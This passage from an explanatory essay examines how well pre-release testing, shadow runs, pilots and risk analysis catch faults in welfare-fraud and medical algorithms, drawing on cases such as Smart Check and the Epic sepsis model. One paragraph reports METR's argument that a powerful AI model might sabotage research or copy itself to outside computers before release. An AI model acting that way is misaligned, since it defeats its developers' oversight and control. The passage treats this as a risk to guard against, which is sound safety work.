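A reviewer could have found the nationality indicator before release by reading the list of inputs, and could have measured its effect by counting flags by nationality. But neither check would have addressed the repayment rule that made the accusations so destructive. For years the tax authority demanded the whole year's benefit back from parents who had made a small mistake or could not prove a small payment, and the courts upheld this. Families would still have faced that rule if the model had flagged every group equally. Officials could have learned how harsh the rule was by working out the repayment for a few typical mistakes, but that would have tested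 the policy rather than the software.

Other welfare agencies failed to check which groups their models flagged. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam officials told Lighthouse Reports that they had never run code to test whether their fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Rotterdam dropped its model after Lighthouse published its findings in 2023. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* argues that the city could have identified the biases beforehand by examining the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy.

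### Health costs in place of health needs

The US algorithm that used health costs to estimate health needs was tested, but against those same costs. Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), had access to the scores and medical records of patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to select people for a programme that gave extra help to patients with complex needs, and automatically identified those with the top 3% of scores for enrolment.

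At that cut-off, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, so they had to be sicker to qualify. When the researchers simulated a selection in which no healthier white patient was chosen over a sicker Black patient, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. The manufacturer could have run both tests before release, because it had data on illness as well as cost. It is hard to establish how long the bias had lasted, but the hospital records dated from 2013 to 2015, at least four years before the study came out.

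### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a US company that sells electronic health record systems, offered hospitals a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic had tested it and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63.

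| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 |
| Stays with sepsis and an alert | 843 |
| Stays with sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it gave alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis. Liu and colleagues add that so many alerts may cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to them. That effect would be hard to measure before release, but Wong and colleagues found the missed cases and false alerts in existing records, and a hospital could have done the same with its own records before it switched the model on.

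Part of the problem was the timing of the model's warnings. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors may place because they already suspect sepsis. A test that counts scores from after doctors suspect sepsis can make the model look good at predicting something they already know. Kamran and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), measured an AUC of 0.62 when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to suspect it, performance fell to about chance.

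In 2022, STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. These changes address both the timing and the differences between hospitals. The Michigan results come from the earlier version at one hospital system, so they do not measure how well the new version works, and they do not apply to every sepsis model. Liu and colleagues cite one other warning system that increased treatment and another whose introduction coincided with a fall in deaths.

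### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its system far more thoroughly than the other public bodies did. The city's caseworkers review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a higher proportion of the applications it investigated.

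The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and its design let people see how each fact affected the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating, which was partly a matter of opinion. More than half were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

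Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so the test came close to a shadow run. It showed that people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and that men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found the opposite bias, with more wrongful flags for women and Dutch nationals.

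The size of the bias depended on the measure used. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and summary results from the city, published four measures for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
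| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation, a model generally cannot treat them equally on all of these measures at once. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

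The city then changed the weights in the training data. Among cases that merited investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for cases that did not merit investigation. Afterwards the two groups were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the city had not tried to correct other differences, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that the model might still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. A council that included benefit recipients opposed the whole project. It pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and called the algorithm disproportionate.

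The city nevertheless had reason to be confident in the model. Internal tests suggested a 20% improvement in accuracy. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model chose applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The pilot, which lasted three or four months in 2023, contradicted both claims. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, which flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that merited investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. Sources differ on whether caseworkers also screened the same applications. The Pulitzer Center describes a human review alongside the model, while Lighthouse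 Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two directly.

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the cases it had learned from merited investigation, which made the threshold too low for ordinary applications. The city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If, for example, the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean that 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. A gap that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women identically. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model because the city could not say "definitely" that the model did not discriminate.

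Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

It is debatable whether Smart Check's final problems were detectable only in use. They appeared in a pilot that had consequences for real applicants, but none of them clearly depended on those consequences. The city had corrected the model in response to the first test, and the pilot seems to have been the corrected model's first trial on new applications. A second trial on applications from early 2023, with no consequences for applicants, might have found the same faults. It would have taken more time and more work by investigators, and the city would still have needed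 enough cases to tell bias from chance.

Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, told Cursor that people can only really identify discrimination after it has occurred (*Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*). Amsterdam's first test is a counterexample, since it exposed unequal treatment before it harmed any applicant. The corrected version supports her view better, because the city believed it had removed the bias until it used the system on real applicants.

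After stopping Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". A test can justify rejecting a new system without showing that the old procedure is better, so the old procedure needs testing too.

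### Which failures become public

British police abandoned another system before any officer used it. The National Data Analytics Solution, a project led by West Midlands Police, built a model to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. In 2020 its developers found a coding error that had made the model look much more accurate than it was, and they dropped the model when the corrected version performed poorly. Outsiders could learn about this because the force's ethics committee publishes its papers. Most organisations have no such committee and little reason to announce that a product failed its tests.

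Harmful systems can also stay hidden. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, recounts that Rotterdam officials accidentally sent reporters key information about the city's model. Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get similar material in other investigations. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a working public employment system, notes that such evaluations of public systems in use are comparatively rare.

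Even published figures may not show how much harm a system did. Britain's DWP wrongly flagged more than 200,000 benefit recipients for possible fraud or error, according to data that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained through freedom of information requests. But *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System* (Qian, 2025) also cites an inquiry by the Information Commissioner's Office that found no evidence of undue harm or financial loss from the department's algorithms. A flag that leads to a quick check by an employee does far less damage than one that stops a payment, so the number of wrongful flags does not show how many people were harmed.

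The known cases are therefore a poor sample for judging testing. Suppose 100 systems have a serious fault before release. Tests find the fault in 80 of them, and the builders quietly repair or drop those systems. The other 20 go into use, and outsiders expose five. Anyone who studied only public scandals would see five failures of testing and none of its 80 successes. The five exposed faults would probably also be cruder than the 15 that remain hidden, because false debts for hundreds of thousands of people attract more attention than a slightly higher error rate for a small group.

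Simple checks could have found the main faults in most of the systems in the table below, but that may be partly because simple faults are the easiest for outsiders to prove. None of these failures was caused mainly by claimants adapting to the system or by feedback from the system's own decisions. Such harms may be rare, or they may seldom leave evidence clear enough for a court or newspaper to use. Cases like these can show that organisations skipped cheap and useful tests, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of all harm such tests would prevent.

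| Group | System | What could have caught the fault before release | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adequately tested | Robodebt | Comparing averaged debts with actual fortnightly earnings | Officials before launch; recipients and the media within about three months of full release |
| Never adequately tested | MiDAS | Investigating a small random sample of its fraud findings | Claimants and their lawyers, within about two years |
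| Never adequately tested | Dutch childcare benefits model | Reading the list of inputs and counting flags by nationality | Parents, a lawyer, the Ombudsman and journalists, over several years |
| Tested on the wrong measure | Health-cost algorithm | Comparing scores with patients' illnesses | Outside researchers, in 2019 |
| Tested on the wrong measure | Epic sepsis model | Trying it on each hospital's past patients and counting only early warnings | Outside researchers, in 2021 |
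| Detectable only in use, at least in part | Smart Check after its correction | Possibly a second trial without consequences, on new applications | The city itself, within months |

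## How much can testing before release prove?

The benefits agency, unlike most of the organisations in those cases, has tested its system, and it needs to know how far to trust the result. That depends mainly on how rare the harm is and how closely the test resembles real use. More realistic tests usually reveal more but are more expensive, and the most realistic ones affect real people.

### Past data and the rule of three

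Testing on held-out past claims is the cheapest method, because the agency already has the records, and it works well for frequent errors. The agency found 190 wrongful flags among 4,900 honest claims, or 3.9%. Allowing for chance, the 95% confidence interval is 3.3% to 4.4%, so the agency can expect between 65 and 87 wrongful flags a week if future claims resemble past ones. The agency knows less about how much fraud the system catches, because the test included only 100 fraudulent claims. The system caught 60 of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 70%.

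Test results depend on which claims the agency holds back. A random fifth of the claims comes from the same months and offices as the rest, so a system can do well on it by relying on patterns that soon disappear. Holding back the most recent months is a harder test. Even so, *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI, warns that tests on past data can substantially overestimate reliability in hospitals, where staff work under time pressure and with incomplete information.

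Rare harms are much harder to rule out. Suppose the agency's software could charge a debt to the wrong person, for example by confusing two people with the same name, and that this happened in none of the 5,000 test claims. Let p be the true probability of such an error in any one claim. If claims are independent, the probability that n claims contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

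(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. If 5,000 claims are tested without an error, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the error rate. At that rate, the agency would charge about 62 people a year for someone else's debt.

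| Claims without an error | Upper 95% bound | People affected a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (the agency's test) | 0.06% | 62 |
| 26,000 (13 weeks of claims) | 0.012% | 12 |
| 104,000 (one year of claims) | 0.003% | 3 |
| 300,000 (nearly three years of claims) | 0.001% | 1 |

To show that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000, the agency needs about 300,000 claims without an error. If one error turns up, it needs about 474,000 claims in total.

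The figure of 62 is not a forecast, and the true number may be zero. The bound of 0.06% means that if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains for bounds of this kind. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.06%.

People can easily misuse the bound by being too cautious. If the agency lists 20 rare harms and its test contains no case of any of them, the bound for all 20 together is still 0.06%. Adding up the 20 separate bounds would wrongly give 1.2%, or about 1,250 people a year. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way, and that decision makers may compare options using different kinds of figures. For example, if caseworkers charge the wrong person in one claim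 in 5,000, or 21 people a year, that average is not comparable with the software's upper bound of 62. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using all the available information and considering the whole range of plausible rates.

### When test claims differ from live ones

The rule of three applies only if the test claims are independent of each other and resemble the live ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the cases the software will handle in use. Past claims may be unrepresentative for many reasons.

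Suppose 1% of live claims arrive through an online form that did not exist when the agency collected its test data. The test gives no information about these claims, and in the worst case the system gets all of them wrong. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 1.06% instead of 0.06%, or 1,100 people a year instead of 62. Testing another 100,000 old claims would hardly lower this bound.

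The claims may also not be independent. If the 5,000 claims came from 500 people with ten claims each, and a mix-up depended on something in a person's file, the agency would have only 500 independent cases. The bound would then be 0.6%, or about 620 wrongly charged debts a year.

The system also has to stay the same for its test results to remain valid. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the software for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. Developers often change AI systems much faster than such a run would allow. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered trials, describes many trials of medical AI as evaluations of systems that are still changing.

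### Other sites and smaller groups

A system can also learn patterns specific to the organisation that supplied its data. Testing it on another organisation's records can reveal this, as it did when the Epic sepsis model performed poorly at Michigan Medicine. Many developers skip this step. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) cites an analysis of 130 medical AI devices approved in the United States, 93 of which had not been assessed at more than one site. Maru et al. (2025) found that about 83% of the medical AI trials they examined took place at a single centre.

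The main difficulty in testing a system on another agency's records is getting access to them and making them comparable. A neighbouring agency may count as fraud what the benefits agency counts as a mistake, and the system would then score badly for reasons unrelated to its quality. A good result at a second site also doesn't guarantee one at a third. If no other agency has similar rules, the benefits agency can at least leave one region out of the training data and test the system there.

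Average results can also hide what happens to a small group. If a group makes up 3% of claimants, it supplies only 150 of the 5,000 test claims. If none of those 150 leads to a wrongly charged debt, the bound for the group is 2%. The group makes about 3,120 claims a year, so the test cannot rule out about 62 wrongly charged debts a year in this group.

The test is weak even at detecting common errors. About 147 of the 150 claims would be honest, so the agency should expect about 6 wrongful flags if the group's true rate were average and about 11 if it were twice the average. If the agency treated 11 or more as a warning, it would get a false alarm about 3% of the time when the group's rate was average, and would miss a doubled rate about 40% of the time. It could test 5,000 claims from this group instead, but that is more than a year and a half of the group's claims, and someone would have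 to establish whether each one was honest.

Published results can make a model look safer for small groups than it is. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction that needs surgery. In the last test, the model detected all six obstructed kidneys among girls. The published confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%, but the model could miss up to 39% of such kidneys and still have at least a 5% chance of detecting all six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The study had no estimate of the detection rate for one postal area.

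### Simulations and stress tests

The agency can use dummy claims to test situations that seldom appear in its records. It could invent twins with the same surname, birth date and address, and see whether the software mixes them up. The results are easy to check because the testers know the right answer in advance. The agency can also leave out earnings data or put a month's claims through the payment system in a day. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* recommends similar tests of medical AI before live use, for instance with images badly distorted by metal.

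These tests can find faults, but they don't give the failure rate in real use, because the testers choose how often each difficult case appears. If the software charges the wrong twin in 30 of 1,000 dummy claims, it has a fault. To estimate how many people this would harm, the agency must also know how many claims such twins make. If they make 20 a year, it should expect one wrongly charged debt every year or two.

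Engineers who test self-driving cars use a systematic version of this calculation, called importance sampling. They test dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then weight the results to reflect how often those situations really occur. The method usually needs a validated model of traffic or very detailed data, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). The agency would need similar knowledge of its claimants, and it can't assign a frequency to a situation that nobody has thought of.

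Passing a hard test also proves less for software than for a physical structure. A bridge that holds 20 tonnes will normally hold 10, but software that processes 20,000 claims in an hour may fail on a single claim with an unusual date. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software failures come from particular combinations of events, not from too much of some identifiable stress, so they regard stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs.

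If the agency uses a language model to summarise claimants' letters, it also has to test how staff use the summaries. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) call tests of a system's capabilities critical but insufficient, because harm also depends on who uses the output and in what circumstances. An invented sentence in a summary does little damage if caseworkers check the original letter. The agency can find out whether they do by giving them realistic dummy letters to process in their usual working time.

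### Shadow runs

A shadow run, which hospitals often call a silent trial, can expose faults that nobody thought to simulate. Kwong and colleagues ran one with their kidney model from August to December 2020. A research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients without showing them to the doctors. The model's AUC had been 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but in the trial it fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model labelled every healthy kidney as obstructed.

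The new patients were younger and more often had an obstruction on the right side, but adjusting for age and side made almost no difference. The cause was largely the image format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. A retrained version reached 0.91 in a second shadow run with 711 kidneys. The first shadow run revealed the problem without affecting any patient's treatment. Testing on the original data could not have revealed it, because all those images had the same format.

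Shadow runs also make it easier to check a system's output, because nobody acts on it. Salako and Muhammad explain that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Similarly, if the agency suspends a payment and the claimant gives up, it may never learn whether the claim was honest. In a shadow run, the agency can process the claim as usual and compare the system's output with the result. It still has to investigate some unflagged claims to find out what the system missed.

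A silent test mainly takes time and staff. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent test of a model that predicted which patients would miss an MRI appointment. Over 5,882 appointments, the model's AUC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 in earlier validation. The mix of patients had also changed, with prostate scans rising from 2–3% of appointments in the training data to 5%. A longer test provides more cases, but the early ones become less representative of current cases as it continues.

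A 13-week shadow run at the benefits agency would cover 26,000 claims and produce about 1,300 flags. The agency's investigators can clear 80 flags a week, so checking them all would take more than 16 weeks, on top of the work from the existing procedure. The bound would fall to about 12 people a year only if someone checked all 26,000 claims and found no wrongly charged debts.

Many shadow runs also measure less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such runs, which overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the outputs against the clinically established truth, and there was relatively little discussion of how people would use the systems. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that even a well-designed run cannot directly show whether a system saves staff time.

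### Pilots and randomised trials

The agency can learn how officials and claimants respond to real decisions only by letting the system make some. A 13-week pilot on a fifth of claims would suspend payment to about 200 honest people. Gupta and colleagues propose weighing the information any evaluation is likely to yield against its ethical harm and cost. Their example is Tesla, which drew wide criticism for testing its self-driving software on public roads in California after the cars were involved in crashes.

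Testing and use therefore differ only in degree. A pilot on a fifth of claims harms fewer people than a full release, but each person harmed loses as much unless the agency watches the results closely and repays them quickly.

The agency can reduce the harm by starting with a small release. Salako and Muhammad describe a method for self-driving cars in which the evidence so far limits the size of each stage of a release, and safe operation then justifies a larger stage. The agency could also keep paying flagged claimants until an investigator has reviewed the case. It would then learn how investigators use the flags, but not how a suspension affects a claimant.

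A pilot alone does not show what would have happened without the system. If fraud falls during the pilot, the cause may be a new law or a better job market. A randomised trial assigns claims at random to the new or old procedure, so that other changes affect both groups equally. At Georgia State University, such a trial provided good evidence that a data-based advising programme helped students graduate.

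Trials of kidney alerts in hospitals show why randomisation matters. These alerts tell doctors when a patient's blood tests indicate acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reviews the trials that preceded its own. Seven of ten non-randomised trials reported better outcomes for patients, such as fewer deaths or shorter stays. The three randomised trials had less favourable results. One found more dialysis among surgical patients who had alerts, and another, from 2021, found higher death rates with alerts in non-teaching hospitals. Results for subgroups can arise by chance, so these findings do not prove that alerts cause deaths, but they are a good reason not to assume that accurate warnings help patients.

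In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no association between alerts and lower mortality. Alerts were associated with more dialysis, more consultations with kidney specialists and a lower risk that the injury would get worse. A test of whether the software read the blood results correctly could not have shown these results.

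Randomised trials need many people to detect an uncommon harm. Suppose 5% of claimants fall behind on rent under the old procedure and 6% under the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the agency needs about 8,100 claimants in each group, or eight weeks of claims, plus the months in which arrears build up. To have the same chance of detecting a rarer harm that rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the agency needs about 470,000 claimants across both groups, or more than four years of claims. Publication also takes time. Maru et al. found that the medical AI studies they examined took a median of 407 days to report results in a journal.

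### Software that must almost never fail

Two papers published in 1993 examined the limits of testing software that lives depend on. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would have to run for more than 1.1 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

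Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures usually show up first. The remaining ones take longer to find, and removing them makes less difference. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one by one, and assumed that the failure rate would keep falling in the same pattern. On that assumption, one program would have needed 23 repairs to become reliable enough, and finding the last of those bugs would have taken 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

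Engineers often protect against hardware failure by installing several copies. They can try something similar with software by having separate teams write three versions that vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But independence is doubtful. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so different programmers tend to get them wrong. The benefits agency has the same problem if it relies on a caseworker to catch the software's errors, because an unusual claim can confuse both.

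Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean test should lead someone to believe. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has this probability of running for a further time t:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has a 50% chance of failing before its running time doubles. If we count claims instead of hours, the formula gives a 50% chance that the agency will wrongly charge a debt for the first time within the next 5,000 claims, or two and a half weeks. The chance of a whole year without a wrongly charged debt is less than 5%.

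Engineers do have prior knowledge of how a team works, how similar products have performed and what other checks have found. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but doubt that such knowledge is usually strong enough. If the builders want a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand, they must essentially believe in the million hours before they begin. A good record helps only a little. If a method has succeeded in all of its first ten projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed in the next is 11/12.

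Later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to use incomplete prior knowledge. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, then calculates with the least favourable assumptions consistent with them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that this could reduce the testing that self-driving cars need to a feasible amount if confidence in them is already relatively high. However, Salako and Muhammad show that the results can still be dangerously optimistic if the records are not detailed enough, for example if they show that a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger.

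Another response is to make the software simpler or to rely on it less. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting critical functions into separate, simple parts that are easier to check. They cite British nuclear guidelines that do not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs greater safety must have other protection. The agency could apply the same idea by not collecting a debt until a person has confirmed who owes it. Even an imperfect check would reduce how reliable the software needs to be, though by less than a calculation would suggest if it assumed that the person's errors were independent of the software's.

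Accelerated testing looks most promising for decision systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing to reach their target, while one that handles a single input a month needs only 16 days. Claims also reach a benefits system slowly. At a tenth of a second per claim, the agency could run 300,000 archived claims in less than nine hours.

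Someone has to decide whether each answer in a test is right. At ten minutes each, checking 300,000 claims would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 years of one employee's working time. Dummy claims avoid this work but may not resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible. The doubts now concern whether the test environment behaves like the real one and whether the method for marking answers is reliable.

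They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit for all software. How much testing can prove depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Most decision systems do not need to be as reliable as an aircraft. If the agency could tolerate a particular error in one claim in 1,000, testing 3,000 representative claims without that error would be enough. Testing is much less useful for errors that are very rare but devastating to the people affected.

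### Danger before release

All these methods assume that a system harms nobody until someone uses it or tests it on real people. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates the most powerful general-purpose AI models, argues that this assumption does not hold for such models. METR contrasts them with cars and toys, for which testing before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, so a test just before public release would come too late. Criminals or a foreign state might steal the model, or employees might secretly misuse it. A model that pursues goals nobody intended might also sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers, either during training or while staff use it internally.

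METR therefore wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to test for dangerous capabilities before employees use it widely. It also recommends stronger security, monitoring of internal use and more openness about how companies make these decisions. Theft is especially hard to deal with once a model has been trained, because someone can steal the files as long as they exist, even if the company withdraws the model from the public or stops its own staff from using it. METR still considers testing before release necessary and thinks it can prevent many harms.

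The argument applies only weakly to a typical fraud model, which cannot suspend a payment from a developer's computer and would be of little use to most thieves. But the records used to train it contain claimants' earnings, addresses and family details, and a leak could hurt those people even if the agency never released the system. The agency therefore needs to check who can read the records when it starts to collect them, long before it has a model to test.

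## How does monitoring of risks named by the programmers work?

Monitoring of programmer-flagged risks starts from what the programmers know about a system but test results don't show. The programmers who built the benefits agency's system assumed that honest people earn about the same every month. They left claims with missing earnings out of the training data because nobody had time to repair them, and they copied the rule that matches claimants to tax records from an older program. Each of these choices works for most people but will be wrong for somebody.

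### The proposal and its authors

The practice of monitoring risks named by the programmers has no settled name. Its closest published form is the Reward Report, which *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and Snoswell, 2022) describes as a living document. A Reward Report tracks the designers' assumptions about what the system is optimising for, and the builders update it as the system changes. The paper deals with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions earn. It criticises the usual documentation for machine learning because it describes a finished model and leaves out feedback and performance after release.

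According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), the form has six sections. One covers performance measures and ways the system could fail, and another covers which outside bodies the system will deal with and how it will stay accountable to them. The approach also suits systems that do not strictly use reinforcement learning but take in data from their surroundings to pursue a goal their designers set. The agency's system fits that description if the agency retrains it on the results of its own flags.

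All of these authors still want systems tested before release. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on the proposal, covers performance before and after release. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which deals with the most powerful AI models, says that assessment before release helps but that developers should expect some problems to surface only later, for example when a model interacts with other systems.

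By contrast, *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (2024) would place the burden on the creator of an automated system, who would have to show before release, as far as possible, that the system is safe and beneficial, so that users do not have to prove harm afterwards. The report also calls for continuous monitoring, so the two positions are compatible unless an organisation uses a promise to monitor as an excuse for skipping a test. Robodebt's builders could have checked averaging against old files, and no monitoring plan would have justified skipping that check.

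### From an assumption to an alarm

The programmers first list the assumptions that the data, the model, its threshold and the surrounding software each depend on to work. The list should include assumptions that are true today, because they can become false when the conditions of use change, as the computing society ACM (2022) points out.

Programmers also need to connect these technical points with their effects on people. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish first-order risks, which come directly from how a system is designed and built, from second-order risks, which arise when the resulting failures affect the world. Training data with too few seasonal workers is a first-order risk, and an eviction after a wrongful flag is a second-order one. Existing lists of software risks are little help with second-order risks. Tan and colleagues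 examined two lists, one of 12 risks and one of 64, and found that only one risk in the first and two in the second concerned harm to users or the wider world. Almost all the others were threats to the organisation or its project.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of two established methods that safety engineers use to work out how a system could fail. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and in nuclear power plants. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A team lists what each component or step has to do, how it could go wrong, the effects and causes of each failure, and the controls that could detect it. The team then scores severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10, multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number, and deals with the highest-scoring failures first. A high detection score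 has to mean that the failure is hard to detect, because a higher product means a higher priority.

One step in the agency's system compares this month's pay with last month's. It could fail by treating a seasonal worker's pay as suspicious. If the team gives this failure 8 for severity, 6 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, its risk priority number is 336.

The product of the three scores looks more exact than it is. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, call the multiplication mathematically flawed because the scores only show rank. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the team gives a debt charged to the wrong person 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, and gives a letter that arrives a day late 2, 9 and 8. Both products are 144, even though the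 wrongly charged debt is far more severe. The agency would do better to sort failures by severity and use the other scores only to order those that are about equally severe.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on how the parts of a system control each other. The team starts with the losses it wants to prevent and the people who would suffer them. It then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions, who or what carries them out, and what feedback they produce. At the agency, a flag instructs the payment software to suspend a payment, an investigator can reverse the suspension, and appeals and investigators' findings are the feedback. For each instruction, the team asks how it could be unsafe and what could cause that.

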